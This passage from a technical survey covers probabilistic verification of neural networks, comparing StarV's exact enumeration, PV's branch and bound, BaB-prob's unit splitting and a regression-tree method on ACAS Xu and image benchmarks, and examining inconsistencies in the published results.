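| Both | α1 + α2 | α1 ≥ 0, α2 ≥ 0, α1 + α2 > 1 | 0.182 |
| Neither | 0 | empty | 0 |

The unrounded probabilities add up to 0.341, as before. The sum needs no correction for overlap, because each input has only one activation pattern and so belongs to only one piece.

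StarV starts from a bounded set, so we cut each input at three standard deviations, which leaves a square. The violating parts of the square have probabilities 0.078, 0.078 and 0.181, which add up to 0.338. The square holds 0.9946 of the distribution, and the remaining 0.0054 could be entirely safe or entirely violating, so the violation probability lies between 0.338 and 0.343. One pass of linear bound propagation over the same square gave a lower bound of 0.24 and no useful upper bound.

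The procedure is the same for larger networks, unit by unit and layer by layer. A unit causes no split if its incoming sum has the same sign everywhere on a star, which linear programming can check. Each unit whose sum changes sign can double the number of stars, though many of the resulting stars are empty.

### Leaving out small pieces

Yes/no verifiers often avoid splitting altogether. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), which extends star sets to images, describes the usual way to do this. Each undecided unit gets a new coefficient, and three inequalities confine that coefficient to a region around the ReLU curve. The resulting star contains all possible outputs, but it no longer specifies how the new coefficients depend on the inputs. The coefficients therefore have no known distribution, and we can't compute a Gaussian probability directly from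 the enlarged star.

StarV's approximate mode instead drops every piece whose probability is below a chosen threshold after each layer. The remaining pieces that violate the property give a lower bound on the violation probability. The upper bound is calculated by assuming that all the dropped pieces violate the property too, which widens the interval by exactly their total probability.

Dropping pieces below a probability threshold can make the bounds loose when violations are rare, because the threshold ignores how much of each piece violates the property. Suppose the inputs of the example network have mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, which makes the true violation probability about 0.007%. The piece with both units on has probability 0.052%. With a threshold of 0.1%, we drop this piece and keep the other three. The lower bound is then 0.006% and the upper bound 0.058%, although only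 about a fiftieth of the dropped piece violates the property. With a threshold of 3%, we also drop both pieces with a single unit on, which leaves only the piece with neither unit on and an interval from 0 to 4.5%.

### StarV on the ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu networks were an obvious test because they have only five inputs each. They are also small, because they were designed to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes that assigns advisories to sensor readings (*Reluplex*, 2017). In *StarV* (2025), Tran, Choi and colleagues analysed 90 queries on networks that violate property 2, 3 or 4. Property 2 is the "clear of conflict" requirement from the first section. Properties 3 and 4 forbid the network from advising "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead. The whole set took about 24 hours on 16 processor cores, and each query took between five seconds and two hours.

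| Query | Threshold | Output pieces | Violating pieces | Probability of violating inputs in the box | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 2, network 1-6 | none | 376,352 | 80,621 | 0.00000907 | 1,287 |
| Property 2, network 1-6 | 0.00001 | 4,874 | 2,662 | 0.00000388 to 0.0538 | 228 |
| Property 3, network 1-7 | none | 500 | 500 | 0.986574 | 7.5 |
| Property 3, network 1-7 | 0.00001 | 190 | 190 | 0.984972 to 0.985307 | 6.6 |
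| Property 4, network 1-9 | none | 471 | 471 | 0.989244 | 7.2 |
| Property 4, network 1-9 | 0.00001 | 142 | 142 | 0.989244 | 5.4 |

A network with 300 ReLU units has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) possible activation patterns. Only a few hundred thousand linear pieces occur in the box for property 2, and StarV can list them all. For networks 1-7 and 1-9, every piece violates the property, so the probability of violation equals the probability of the box.

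The input mass for property 2 is 0.986574, or 0.9973 to the fifth power, which is the mass for five independent inputs when the box extends three standard deviations on each side of the mean. For property 4 it is 0.989244, or 0.9973 to the fourth power, which fits a box in which only four inputs vary. The normal distribution was evidently fitted to the box and not to records of real encounters, so the result of 9.07 in a million is not an estimate of how often an aircraft would get bad advice.

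Tran, Choi and colleagues also give a range for the unbounded normal distribution. For property 2 on network 1-6, it runs from 0.0009% to 1.34%, because 1.34% of the distribution lies outside the box. That tail is almost 1,500 times as large as the violation probability inside the box, so the exact geometry contributes almost nothing to the upper end. Property 2 applies only to inputs inside its box, so the tail can contain violations only if an engineer wants the same requirement to hold there.

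The approximate mode was more than five times faster on this query, but its upper bound of 5.4% is about 6,000 times the exact-mode value. Marabou and nnenum gave a yes/no answer far more quickly, in 167 seconds and 1.6 seconds, because both stop at the first violating input. NNV, which also enumerates all the pieces, took almost four hours.

### Two results that do not fit

Tran, Choi and colleagues checked their results against Monte Carlo sampling, which draws random inputs and counts the violations. For property 2 on network 1-6, ten million samples gave a violation probability of 4 in ten million, or four violations. If the exact-mode value of 9.07 in a million were right, there should have been about 91. The probability of four or fewer would then be below one in 10³⁰, so chance doesn't explain the difference. Four violations are compatible with a true probability of up to about one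 in a million, roughly a ninth of the exact-mode value.

The approximate mode doesn't resolve the conflict. Its lower bound of 3.88 in a million comes from only 2,662 violating pieces and still implies 39 expected hits, so the many improbable pieces that the threshold removes cannot be the only cause of the discrepancy.

The other inconsistency is in property 3 on network 1-7, where the approximate mode reports an upper bound of 0.985307, lower than the exact-mode value of 0.986574. An upper bound that adds back all the dropped probability can't be lower than the exact value. About 0.13% of the distribution is unaccounted for, either because some masses were wrong or because the program didn't record everything it dropped. The exact mode does better on this network, where its 500 pieces add up to the input mass to six decimal places.

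Li and colleagues later compared ProbStar with their own method, which uses boxes built with regression trees. They obtained a violation probability of at least 0.28% for property 2 on network 1-6, about 300 times the StarV value, although they also describe the unsafe output differently.

### The Gaussian mass of a polytope

One possible cause of the gap with sampling is the way probabilities are computed from the geometry. In the exact mode, the geometry is exact apart from rounding. The pieces are polytopes, regions with flat walls, and together they cover the violating inputs in the box. But the probability that a normal variable falls in a polytope generally has no closed form. For a box with sides parallel to the axes and independent inputs, the probability is a product of differences of Φ. Slanted walls make the limits of one variable depend on the others, so the integral usually has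 to be estimated numerically. The piece with both units on in the example network was an exception because of its symmetry.

*The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (Botev, 2016) reviews the standard estimator, which Alan Genz published in 1992, and proposes a better one. Genz's method handles one variable at a time. For the piece with both units on, we draw x1 from the positive half of the normal distribution, which has probability 0.5. We then find the probability that x2 is large enough, given x1, and multiply the two probabilities. If x1 is 0.3, then x2 must exceed 0.7, which has probability 0.242, and the product is 0.121. If x1 is 1.2, then x2 only has to be positive, and the product is 0.25. The average of these products over many draws approaches 0.182.

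This works well when the products are similar. If a few rare draws contribute most of the integral, a run may miss them all. The average is then far too low, and so is the error estimate, because the sampled products are similar to each other. Botev shifts the sampling distribution towards the part of the polytope that contributes most to the integral, choosing the shift that minimizes the largest possible product. For most polytopes far out in the tail, the relative error of Botev's estimator shrinks to zero as the probability does, whereas that of Genz's estimator can grow without limit.

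StarV needs such a probability for each of 80,621 violating pieces, and the probabilities average about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. An average error that large would be enough to explain the whole gap with Monte Carlo. The pieces also don't satisfy the assumption in Botev's analysis that there are no more constraints than variables. An ACAS Xu piece has five variables, but it has ten inequalities for the box, four for property 2, and one for every split.

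Independent reruns of this query in exact mode on one laptop gave 15.6 in a million with eight processor cores, 6.8 with four and 7.2 with one. The regions don't depend on the number of cores, so here too the most likely source of the spread is the numerical estimation of their masses.

Even so, numerical error may not explain the gap. Botev warns mainly of underestimation, whereas StarV's value is higher than the sampled one. An unbiased estimator can occasionally give a value that is much too high, but all three reruns gave at least 16 times the sampled value, which suggests a more systematic cause. The sampler may have used a slightly different normal distribution from the one in the analysis, or either program may have a bug. Running the sampler and the exact mode on a network with a known answer, such as the example network, would narrow down the cause.

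The exact mode isn't sound because it adds up estimates of each piece's probability. Botev's method could help because it also gives deterministic upper and lower bounds on each probability. Adding these up over all the pieces would give a guaranteed interval, provided someone extends the bounds to polytopes with more walls than variables.

One argument Tran, Choi and colleagues give for exact enumeration is that sampling needs many draws, and may run out of memory, when violations are rare. Memory should not be a problem, since a program can process the samples in batches and keep only the count. The time required is a real drawback. If the true probability is 4 in ten million, a relative error of 10% requires about 250 million samples. At the speed of the StarV test, that would take an hour and a half, compared with 21 minutes for the exact mode.

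### Requirements that extend over time

A controller acts repeatedly, so an engineer may have requirements for a whole sequence of states. ProbStar Temporal Logic is a language for expressing them. Its formulas combine linear conditions on the state using "and", "or" and "not", and operators such as "always" and "eventually" over a fixed number of time steps. The system is a loop in which a network chooses an action and a linear model computes the next state, which becomes the network's next input.

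All states in one sequence depend on the same starting coefficients α. "The distance is safe at every step from 1 to 5" therefore just adds the inequalities of all five steps to one star. "Eventually" is harder, because a condition may hold at several different times, and the corresponding sets of starting states overlap. For two sets S1 and S2, the probability is

P(S1 or S2) = P(S1) + P(S2) − P(S1 and S2)

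With n overlapping sets, the full formula has up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms, or about a million for n = 20. Each term is a Gaussian integral over a polytope. StarV can either evaluate the full formula or compute only a lower and an upper bound. The probability of the most likely single set is one simple lower bound.

The main test case is an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a car a safe distance behind a lead vehicle. In the version that Tran, Yang and colleagues describe, a network with five layers of 20 ReLU units chooses the car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The lead vehicle brakes suddenly, and the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the car would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. The starting position and speed of each vehicle are uncertain.

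For one temporal property of a controller of this size, StarV computed a satisfaction probability of 0.9512 at 10, 20, 30 and 50 time steps. It took 1.8 seconds for 10 steps and 29 seconds for 50, whereas an earlier method, NeuroSymbolic, took 13 and 357 seconds. The probability may be the same each time because it is just the mass of the starting set, with each of the four uncertain values cut at 2.5 standard deviations from its mean. A normal variable lies within that range with probability 0.98758, and the fourth power of that is 0.9512.

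The NeuroSymbolic results support this reading. That method computes a margin by which the property holds, and the margin was positive over the whole starting set. If this reading is right, the controller satisfies the property from every starting state in the analysis, and the missing 4.9% is states the analysis left out. The figure of 0.9512 therefore does not mean that the controller fails one time in twenty.

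Tran gives an example in which the probability does depend on the controller. The formula describes a bad event in which the gap becomes unsafe at some point within T steps and stays unsafe for the next five. Its probability is about 3.4 in a billion for T = 10, 1.9% for T = 20 and 1.2% for T = 30. The last two figures can't both be right if the set-up was the same, because anything that happens within 20 steps also happens within 30. The reported intervals are narrow and don't overlap, so loose bounds don't explain the discrepancy. Errors in the many overlap terms could explain it, but so could a change in the starting conditions.

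### Where exact enumeration stops working

The method only works if the network is piecewise linear. StarV can compute probabilities for networks that use ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope where ReLU is flat) or activation functions that rise linearly between two flat ends. Smooth functions such as tanh have no linear pieces to enumerate. The inputs must be normally distributed with a known mean and covariance, although related methods accept a range of distributions.

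In a control loop, the model of the vehicle or machine must be linear too, and this restriction can change the answer. Tran, Yang and colleagues tested their cruise controller with a linear vehicle model and with one that includes a small friction term. When the lead vehicle started at 29 to 30 metres per second, the linear system was safe. The system with friction was unsafe for every range of starting speeds they tried. This surprised them because the term is small and the network had worked well on the linear model it was trained with. A precise probability for the linear system would not have shown that the system with friction was unsafe.

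The number of pieces is the hardest limit to get around. Splits multiply with the number of undecided units, and again at every time step of a control loop. The size of the state matters less. Tran, Choi and colleagues handled up to 10,000 dimensions for linear systems without a network. StarV's yes/no mode handles VGG16, a large image classifier, with changes to 3,000 pixels, but those changes were only 0.001/255 in size. The final star had 4,871 coefficients, more than the number of pixels that changed. The largest network in StarV's table of violation probabilities has 300 units and five inputs.

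## Guaranteed intervals from branch and bound

StarV lists every linear piece of the network, including those in parts of the input space where the property clearly holds. Branch and bound avoids most of that work. It divides the input space into parts, tries to prove that each part is wholly safe or wholly violating, and divides a part further only if neither proof succeeds. Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published the idea in 1960 for discrete optimization problems, and the leading yes/no verifiers now rely on it.

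To get a probability, we add up the probabilities of the parts. Let V be the total for the parts proved violating and U the total for the undecided parts. Then

V ≤ P(violation) ≤ V + U

Dividing boxes further can only move probability out of U, so the lower end of the interval never falls and the upper end never rises. We can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. The exact count in the first section also cuts boxes in half, but it gives no answer until it has classified every box.

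### Nine boxes on the example network

Take y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) again, with independent standard normal inputs, and count y > 1 as a violation. We cut each axis at 0 and 1, which gives nine boxes, eight of them unbounded. Each input is below 0 with probability 0.5, between 0 and 1 with probability 0.341, and above 1 with probability 0.159. Because the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its two intervals. To classify a box, we compare the network's lowest and highest outputs on it with 1.

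| | x2 below 0 | x2 from 0 to 1 | x2 above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 below 0 | safe, 0.250 | safe, 0.171 | violating, 0.079 |
| x1 from 0 to 1 | safe, 0.171 | undecided, 0.117 | violating, 0.054 |
| x1 above 1 | violating, 0.079 | violating, 0.054 | violating, 0.025 |

A box that only touches the line y = 1 counts as decided, because an edge has probability zero. The five violating boxes have a total probability of 0.292, and the undecided square could add at most 0.117, so the violation probability lies between 0.292 and 0.409.

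Next we halve both sides of the undecided square. Of the four smaller squares, the one nearest the origin is safe and the one farthest from it is violating. The line x1 + x2 = 1 crosses the other two, so they stay undecided. The interval is now 0.315 to 0.372, and another round of halving narrows it to 0.327 to 0.356. We never reach the true value, 0.341, exactly, because the line always crosses some squares, but we may not need the exact value. Nine boxes are enough to prove that the violation probability is below 50%, while proving that it is below 35% takes at least one more round of halving.

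In this example, each round doubles the number of undecided squares and roughly halves their total probability. With n inputs, the boundary between safe and violating inputs has n − 1 dimensions, so halving the width of the interval takes about 2^(n−1) times as many boxes along the boundary. That factor is 2 for two inputs and 16 for five. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it is more than 10^235, unless the boundary depends on only a few of the pixels.

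### How PV chooses and cuts boxes

Boetius and colleagues released their tool PV in 2024 and revised the paper in January 2025. PV starts with an interval from 0 to 1 for the probability of a violation and one box that contains every possible input. In each round, it takes a batch of the undecided boxes with the largest probabilities, since deciding those would narrow the interval most. It runs CROWN on the whole batch in parallel, adds the probability of each decided box to the total for inputs that satisfy the property or the total for inputs that violate it, and cuts each remaining box in the batch in two.

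Each cut divides the range of one input, and the rule depends on the kind of input:

- If the input is continuous and bounded, PV cuts its range in the middle.
- If it is unbounded in both directions, PV cuts at 0. A range that starts at a and has no upper limit is cut at 2a or at 1, whichever is larger. Repeated cuts therefore fall at 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, until the unbounded remainder is too improbable for PV to select. The nine boxes above use the first two of these cuts.
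- For whole numbers, such as a person's age, PV cuts in the same way and then rounds the limits of the two halves to whole numbers.
- A categorical input reaches the network as a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks the category. PV separates one category from all the others.

PV also needs a rule for choosing which input to cut. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side of the box. In their experiments, Boetius and colleagues use a rule called BaBSB, which tries a cut along every input. It bounds both halves with interval arithmetic, a quick method that tracks only the lowest and highest value of each unit, and picks the input that gives the best bound. In a test on 18 small fairness problems with a limit of 15 minutes, PV solved all 18 with BaBSB but only eight when it always cut the longest side. It solved 14 when it used BaBSB but replaced CROWN with interval arithmetic.

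PV accepts any input distribution for which the probability of a box has a formula. This includes discrete distributions, independent continuous variables whose cumulative distribution functions have formulas, mixtures of these, and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from conditional probabilities. PV's pieces are all boxes, so it avoids the slanted polytopes whose probability StarV has to estimate numerically.

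The probability of a box has no formula for correlated normal inputs either. Boetius and colleagues handle this case by putting a linear layer in front of the network. If the inputs have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ = AAᵀ, and u is a vector of independent standard normal variables, then Au + μ has the required distribution. PV treats u as the input, so its boxes are boxes in u. For example, if x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation 0.6, then the layer can compute them as x1 = u1 and x2 = 0.6u1 + 0.8u2.

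The extra layer makes the boxes fit the network less well. In the example network, a cut at x2 = 0 removes the kink of the second ReLU from both halves. After the change of variables, that kink runs along the slanted line 0.6u1 + 0.8u2 = 0, so no cut in u1 or u2 lines up with it. The sides of a box in the original inputs also become slanted. PV can handle a region with slanted sides by bounding the probability of a violation inside the region and the probability of the region itself, then dividing the first by the second.

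### Soundness, completeness and rounding

Boetius and colleagues prove that PV's interval contains the true probability after every round, as long as the bounds on the network's output are valid. This holds because PV counts a box as safe or violating only after proving that it is, and the boxes don't overlap.

The interval never widens, because PV never reverses its decision on a box. CROWN sometimes gives a worse bound on a smaller box, which can delay a decision. For example, if the input z of a single ReLU lies between −3 and 2, CROWN uses 0 as its lower line, so the lower bound is 0. If z lies between −1 and 2, CROWN uses the line z, and the lower bound drops to −1, even though a ReLU's output is never negative.

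The completeness theorem states that PV eventually determines whether a condition on the probabilities holds, provided two assumptions are met. First, the probabilities must not lie exactly on the threshold, because an interval that shrinks towards the threshold may always contain it. Second, the network's output must have zero probability of lying exactly on the boundary of the property. The example network fails the second assumption if the property is about whether y exceeds 0, since y is exactly 0 for a quarter of all standard normal inputs. Boetius and colleagues consider both assumptions mild because one can shift the threshold slightly.

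The theorem also requires that PV eventually cut every input and examine every box with positive probability, and that the output bounds converge as the boxes shrink. CROWN meets the last condition. Cutting the longest side ensures that every input is eventually cut, but BaBSB, the rule used in the experiments, might never cut some inputs, so the theorem does not cover that version of PV. A variant that cuts the longest side at regular intervals is covered, and it also solved all 18 fairness problems, slightly more slowly. Neither version has a useful limit on its running time.

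The proofs assume exact arithmetic. Boetius and colleagues write that an implementation must also allow for floating-point errors and that they do not address this. The practical effect is probably small. If rounding made PV count a box as safe by mistake, the violating inputs in that box could violate the property by at most the rounding error. Few inputs are that close to the boundary unless the network is nearly flat there. A certification authority that wanted a strict proof would still need a version of PV that rounds every bound outwards.

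### PV on the ACAS Xu networks

Before PV, one of the few tools for this general problem was SpaceScanner, which Converse, Filieri and colleagues presented in 2020. It divides the input space into polytopes using concolic execution, which runs a program on actual inputs and records the conditions that determined its path. In a ReLU network, these conditions are the signs of the units' incoming sums.

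Converse and colleagues measured how robust one ACAS Xu network is around 25 reference inputs, five for each advisory. Boetius and colleagues repeated the experiment with PV. They let the first two input variables move by up to 5% of their range, with a uniform distribution, and kept the other three fixed. For each reference input and each of the five advisories, PV bounded the probability of that advisory within an interval at most 0.1 percentage points wide. The 125 problems took 21 seconds on average, with a median of 6 seconds and a maximum of 209. Converse and colleagues had reported an average of 33 minutes for SpaceScanner.

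Hardware doesn't explain this difference, because PV ran on a four-core desktop processor from 2013 and SpaceScanner on a much faster server. But the problems were not identical. The ACAS Xu training data are not public, so Boetius and colleagues drew their own reference inputs at random. SpaceScanner's code is not public either, so they took the 33-minute figure from the earlier paper. These problems are also easy for a method that splits the input space into boxes, because only two inputs vary.

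For each of the 20 reference inputs where the network advised a turn, the probability that it gave the same advice for nearby inputs was at most 7.5%. Its most likely advice was always "clear of conflict", with a probability between 62% and 97%. Boetius and colleagues note that Converse and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about this network, and that 25 points are too few to support either conclusion.

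The violation rate for property 2, where all five inputs vary, is a harder test. Boetius and colleagues used it to compare PV with ProVe_SLR, a parallel version of the exact count by Marzari, Roncolato and Farinelli.

| Network | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour | Exact rate | Time for exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
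| 4-9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

Every interval contains the exact rate, which is good evidence that both programs are correct. By contrast, the results of StarV's exact mode did not match those of its own sampling test. The exact counter also ran on a modern processor and a graphics card. An engineer who only needs to know that the rate is below 3% would have the answer for networks 4-3 and 4-9 within a minute.

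The comparison with ε-ProVe, the probably sound method from the first section, is closer. Within a minute, PV reached a tighter upper bound than ε-ProVe on 16 of the 36 networks to which property 2 applies, and it was also faster on 13 of those. PV's bounds are certain, while ε-ProVe's hold with 99.9% confidence. But on four networks, ε-ProVe reported an upper bound of 0.00% after about one second, while PV's was still between 0.54% and 1.37% after a minute. This is because PV has to prove the property on nearly the whole box before it can show that violations are very rare.

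Some ACAS Xu problems are much harder for PV. After an hour, its interval was still 0% to 30% for property 7 on network 1-9 and 0% to 15% for property 8 on network 2-9.

### Splitting on the sign of a unit

For large networks, the best yes/no verifiers split on the state of a hidden unit instead of on an input. Boetius and colleagues called this promising for computing probabilities too, but warned that it produces regions that are not boxes and whose probability takes a lot of computation. *BaB-prob*, a September 2025 paper by Wang and Tsiotras of the Georgia Institute of Technology, splits on hidden units in this way.

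BaB-prob picks a ReLU unit whose incoming sum can have either sign and creates two branches, one where the sum is at least 0 and one where it is negative. In each branch the unit is simply linear, so linear bound propagation no longer has to enclose its kink. The branches are not boxes, but BaB-prob can enclose them with linear conditions. Let f be the margin by which the property holds, and consider a branch in which unit i is on and unit j is off, with incoming sums z_i and z_j. Using L for the linear lower function of each quantity and U for the upper one, the probability that the input is in this branch and meets the property is

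at least P(L_f > 0, L_i ≥ 0, U_j < 0)

at most P(U_f > 0, U_i ≥ 0, L_j < 0)

The lower bound counts only inputs that certainly belong to the branch and certainly meet the property. The upper bound counts all inputs that might do both. Adding up the bounds over all branches gives an interval for the overall probability. The next branch BaB-prob splits is always the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

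On the example network with standard normal inputs, this takes three splits. The first, on the sign of x1, raises the earlier lower bound of 0.24 to about 0.29 and gives an upper bound of about 0.91. Splitting both branches on the sign of x2 leaves nothing to enclose, so the bounds meet at 0.341, which never happens when we cut boxes instead.

The same argument shows that BaB-prob is complete for every ReLU network, even if the probability lies exactly on the threshold. A network has finitely many units, and the bounds for a branch coincide once the sign of every unit is fixed on that branch. But in the worst case, BaB-prob has to list all the linear pieces, as StarV does.

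### Choosing the unit by its uncertainty level

A split can also be a poor one. For a unit in a deep layer, the incoming sum is not a linear function of the input, so BaB-prob only knows a lower and an upper function for it. Inputs for which the lower function is negative and the upper one is not could belong to either branch. Wang and Tsiotras call the probability of such inputs the unit's uncertainty level:

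q = P(L_i < 0, U_i ≥ 0)

If q is large, both new branches may have wide gaps. For a first-layer unit, q is always zero because the unit's incoming sum is exactly linear in the inputs.

One version of BaB-prob splits all the undecided units in one layer before moving to the next, so every unit it splits has an uncertainty level of zero. The other version ranks units using a score from yes/no verification that estimates how much splitting each unit would improve the bound on the output. It then splits the highest-ranked unit with an uncertainty level of at most 0.01.

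Which version works better depends on the network. On 12 fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, the layer-order version always settled at least as many problems as the scoring version. For an MNIST network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 units, it settled 57% of the problems, compared with 20% for the scoring version. On the ten convolutional networks, the scoring version always did at least as well, and it sometimes needed only a hundredth as many splits. A convolutional layer can have tens of thousands of units, so working through them in order wastes most of the time on units that hardly affect the answer.

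### Sampling inside the bounds

The bounds for a branch are probabilities of regions with slanted sides, and calculating them involves the same integral that is hard to compute in StarV. For distributions other than the normal, Wang and Tsiotras suggest numerical integration or random sampling. But their experiments use sampling even for normal inputs, because computing the integrals in high dimensions takes too long. They estimate each probability from 100,000 random inputs.

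In practice, BaB-prob is only probably sound because its bounds are estimates, although Wang and Tsiotras call it sound in their theorem. They calculate a confidence for each answer from Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent random terms strays from its mean. The confidence exceeded 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems that BaB-prob settled. For 99.99% confidence with a threshold of 95%, the estimated bound must exceed the threshold by roughly 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on how many branches the probability is split across.

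The true confidence may be somewhat lower. The formula requires the true probabilities of the branches, but Wang and Tsiotras use estimates. BaB-prob also keeps running if the confidence is too low when it first reaches an answer, and stops once the confidence is high enough or time runs out. Checking repeatedly and stopping at a favourable moment raises the chance of an error, and the formula does not correct for this.

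A simpler alternative, which needs no splitting, is to run the network on 100,000 random inputs and count the violations. When the probability is near 95%, this estimate has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. Wang and Tsiotras use this direct sampling as the reference answer in a test on 60 toy networks, where BaB-prob and PV both agreed with it every time. Splitting on units has an advantage over direct sampling only if the branch probabilities come with guaranteed bounds, such as those that an extension of Botev's method might give.

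### Input splitting and unit splitting by number of inputs

The experiments in *BaB-prob* are still useful for comparing the two ways of splitting. PV performed badly on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 units, it settled 33% of the problems, while both versions of BaB-prob settled all of them. On four of the ten convolutional networks, PV settled none. PROVEN, which makes a single pass and never splits, settled at least as many problems as PV on all 22 networks. With hundreds of inputs, two minutes of splitting boxes gave PV no advantage over that single pass. PV counts a box only if it can decide the whole box, while PROVEN also counts the part of a box where the linear function is positive.

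Wang and Tsiotras also adapted benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition, replacing each input region with normally distributed noise of about the same extent. The table gives the share of problems that each method settled within two minutes.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob, layer order | BaB-prob, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cersyve (control tasks) | 2 to 5 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
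| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 42% | 99% | 100% |
| Collins RUL | 400 to 800 | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| ReLU-splitter, MNIST | 784 | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| CORA | 784 to 3,072 | 17% | 59% | 34% |
| ReLU-splitter, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 47% | 80% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 7% | 52% | 57% |

PV does better on two of the three sets with at most five inputs, and BaB-prob does better on every set with more inputs. The advantage apparently shifts somewhere between 5 and 30 inputs, though no benchmark covers that range. ACAS Xu combines few inputs with 300 units, which suits PV. Its box for property 2 contains hundreds of thousands of linear pieces, far too many for BaB-prob to separate in two minutes. The number of inputs is not the only factor, since PROVEN already settles 92% of the Collins RUL problems without splitting.

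The test probably understates PV's speed on small inputs. PV gains most of its speed from processing many boxes in parallel, but Wang and Tsiotras used batches of only four to eight, compared with 16,384 in the toy test. Larger batches wouldn't make PV practical for images, where the number of boxes grows far beyond what any computer can process.

### Boxes proposed by a regression tree

PV cuts each box in the middle, regardless of where the boundary between safe and violating inputs lies. In April 2026, Li and colleagues presented a method that looks for the boundary first. It takes the undecided box with the largest probability and draws random points in it, some from the input distribution and some uniformly. If it finds both safe and violating points, it draws more and tends to keep those whose output is close to the boundary. It then fits a regression tree, a standard model that repeatedly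 splits a region along single variables so that the outputs in each part are similar. Each part becomes a new box, which CROWN checks.

The method uses samples only to choose where to cut, so a misleading sample wastes time but can't make the interval wrong. As in PV, only boxes that CROWN has decided count towards the bounds. The method works with any activation function that CROWN supports.

Li and colleagues compared their method with ProbStar, the method behind StarV, on property 2 and nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs. The table gives the interval widths in percentage points. The last column gives PV's interval widths from the test by Boetius and colleagues, which used uniformly distributed inputs.

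| Network | Regression tree | Seconds | ProbStar | PV after 1 minute, uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 1.5 | 47 | 6.3 | not tested |
| 2-2 | 6.8 | 241 | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| 2-9 | 4.6 | 249 | 12.0 | 1.3 |
| 3-1 | 4.9 | 190 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 3-6 | 6.7 | 360 | 10.0 | 5.2 |
| 3-7 | 7.6 | 386 | 8.6 | 3.3 |
| 4-1 | 3.8 | 155 | 8.4 | 1.5 |
| 4-7 | 6.6 | 382 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| 5-3 | 2.7 | 81 | 4.6 | 0.5 |

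The regression-tree intervals are narrower than ProbStar's on every network because the method proves more inputs safe. Its maximum for the violation probability is lower on every network, ranging from 1.5% to 8.7%, compared with 4.6% to 12.1% for ProbStar. ProbStar proved a higher minimum on eight of the nine networks, but the maximum matters more for a safety case. The regression-tree method was also faster, although it ran on a GPU and ProbStar ran on a CPU. The narrowest interval is for network 1-6, on which Li and colleagues also tried 250 combinations of settings.

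These results don't show that the regression tree beats PV. The comparison includes a branch-and-bound baseline, with a citation to Boetius and colleagues, that timed out after two hours on all nine networks. But this baseline always cuts the longest side, and PV solved fewer than half of the fairness problems with that rule. PV with BaBSB reached narrower intervals within a minute on all eight shared networks, on much older hardware. The input distributions and the descriptions of the violation differ, so this is not a direct comparison either. Both methods have public code, so it would be easy to test them on the same problems.

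The widths also depend on when the method stops. In theory, it continues until the total probability of the undecided boxes is below a chosen limit. In the experiments, it stopped once no single undecided box had a probability above 0.001%. Network 3-7 must therefore have had at least 7,600 undecided boxes left, and more time would have narrowed the interval.

The intervals become much wider with more inputs. Li and colleagues tested two controllers for landing a simulated rocket stage, each with nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 units. The property requires the controller to counteract a tilt of 6 to 20 degrees. In the four cases, the intervals were 8, 23, 27 and 65 percentage points wide, compared with 36 to 83 for ProbStar. The 65-point interval is too wide to tell us much about whether the rocket is safe. But that run took only 34 seconds and stopped when no undecided box had a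 probability above 0.1%, so the method may be able to produce a narrower interval.

The intervals were between 1.4 and 7.8 points wide on versions of the ACAS Xu networks with the smooth activation function tanh, and the runs took between one and 22 minutes. Cutting the longest side gave wider intervals on all nine networks and took the full half hour on seven. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still explode as the number of inputs grows. They also found that a box that barely touches the boundary may need many cuts before its large safe part counts, and they suggest shrinking such boxes instead of cutting them.

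### Other work from 2026

*Propagation of Interval Belief Structures and Imprecise Copulas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) does not require the input distribution to be known exactly. An interval belief structure assigns probability to whole intervals without specifying how it is spread inside them, and an imprecise copula bounds how strongly the variables depend on each other. Carrying both through the network gives sound lower and upper bounds on the probability that a linear property holds. The method has not yet been implemented, so the width of these bounds on ACAS Xu is unknown.

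*Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (2026) tracks the input density through the network, aiming to show that most of it lands in the desired range. Its two methods approximate that density, so they do not produce a guaranteed interval.

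## Estimates from random samples

The methods described so far analyse the network's weights, and most of them slow down sharply as the number of inputs or units grows. Sampling needs neither the weights nor a formula for the input density. We draw samples from the input distribution, run the network on each one and count the violations. The number of samples needed for a given precision is the same for a network with 3,072 inputs as for one with five.

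### What a count of violations proves

If n independent draws contain k violations, k/n estimates the violation probability, and the Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) gives a range for it. The upper end of the 95% interval is the largest probability at which k or fewer violations would have at least a 2.5% chance. The lower end is the smallest probability at which k or more would have at least a 2.5% chance. Over many repetitions of the experiment, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true probability, whatever its value and however small n is. In the example network with standard normal inputs, 341 violations in 1,000 draws give an interval from 31% to 37%.

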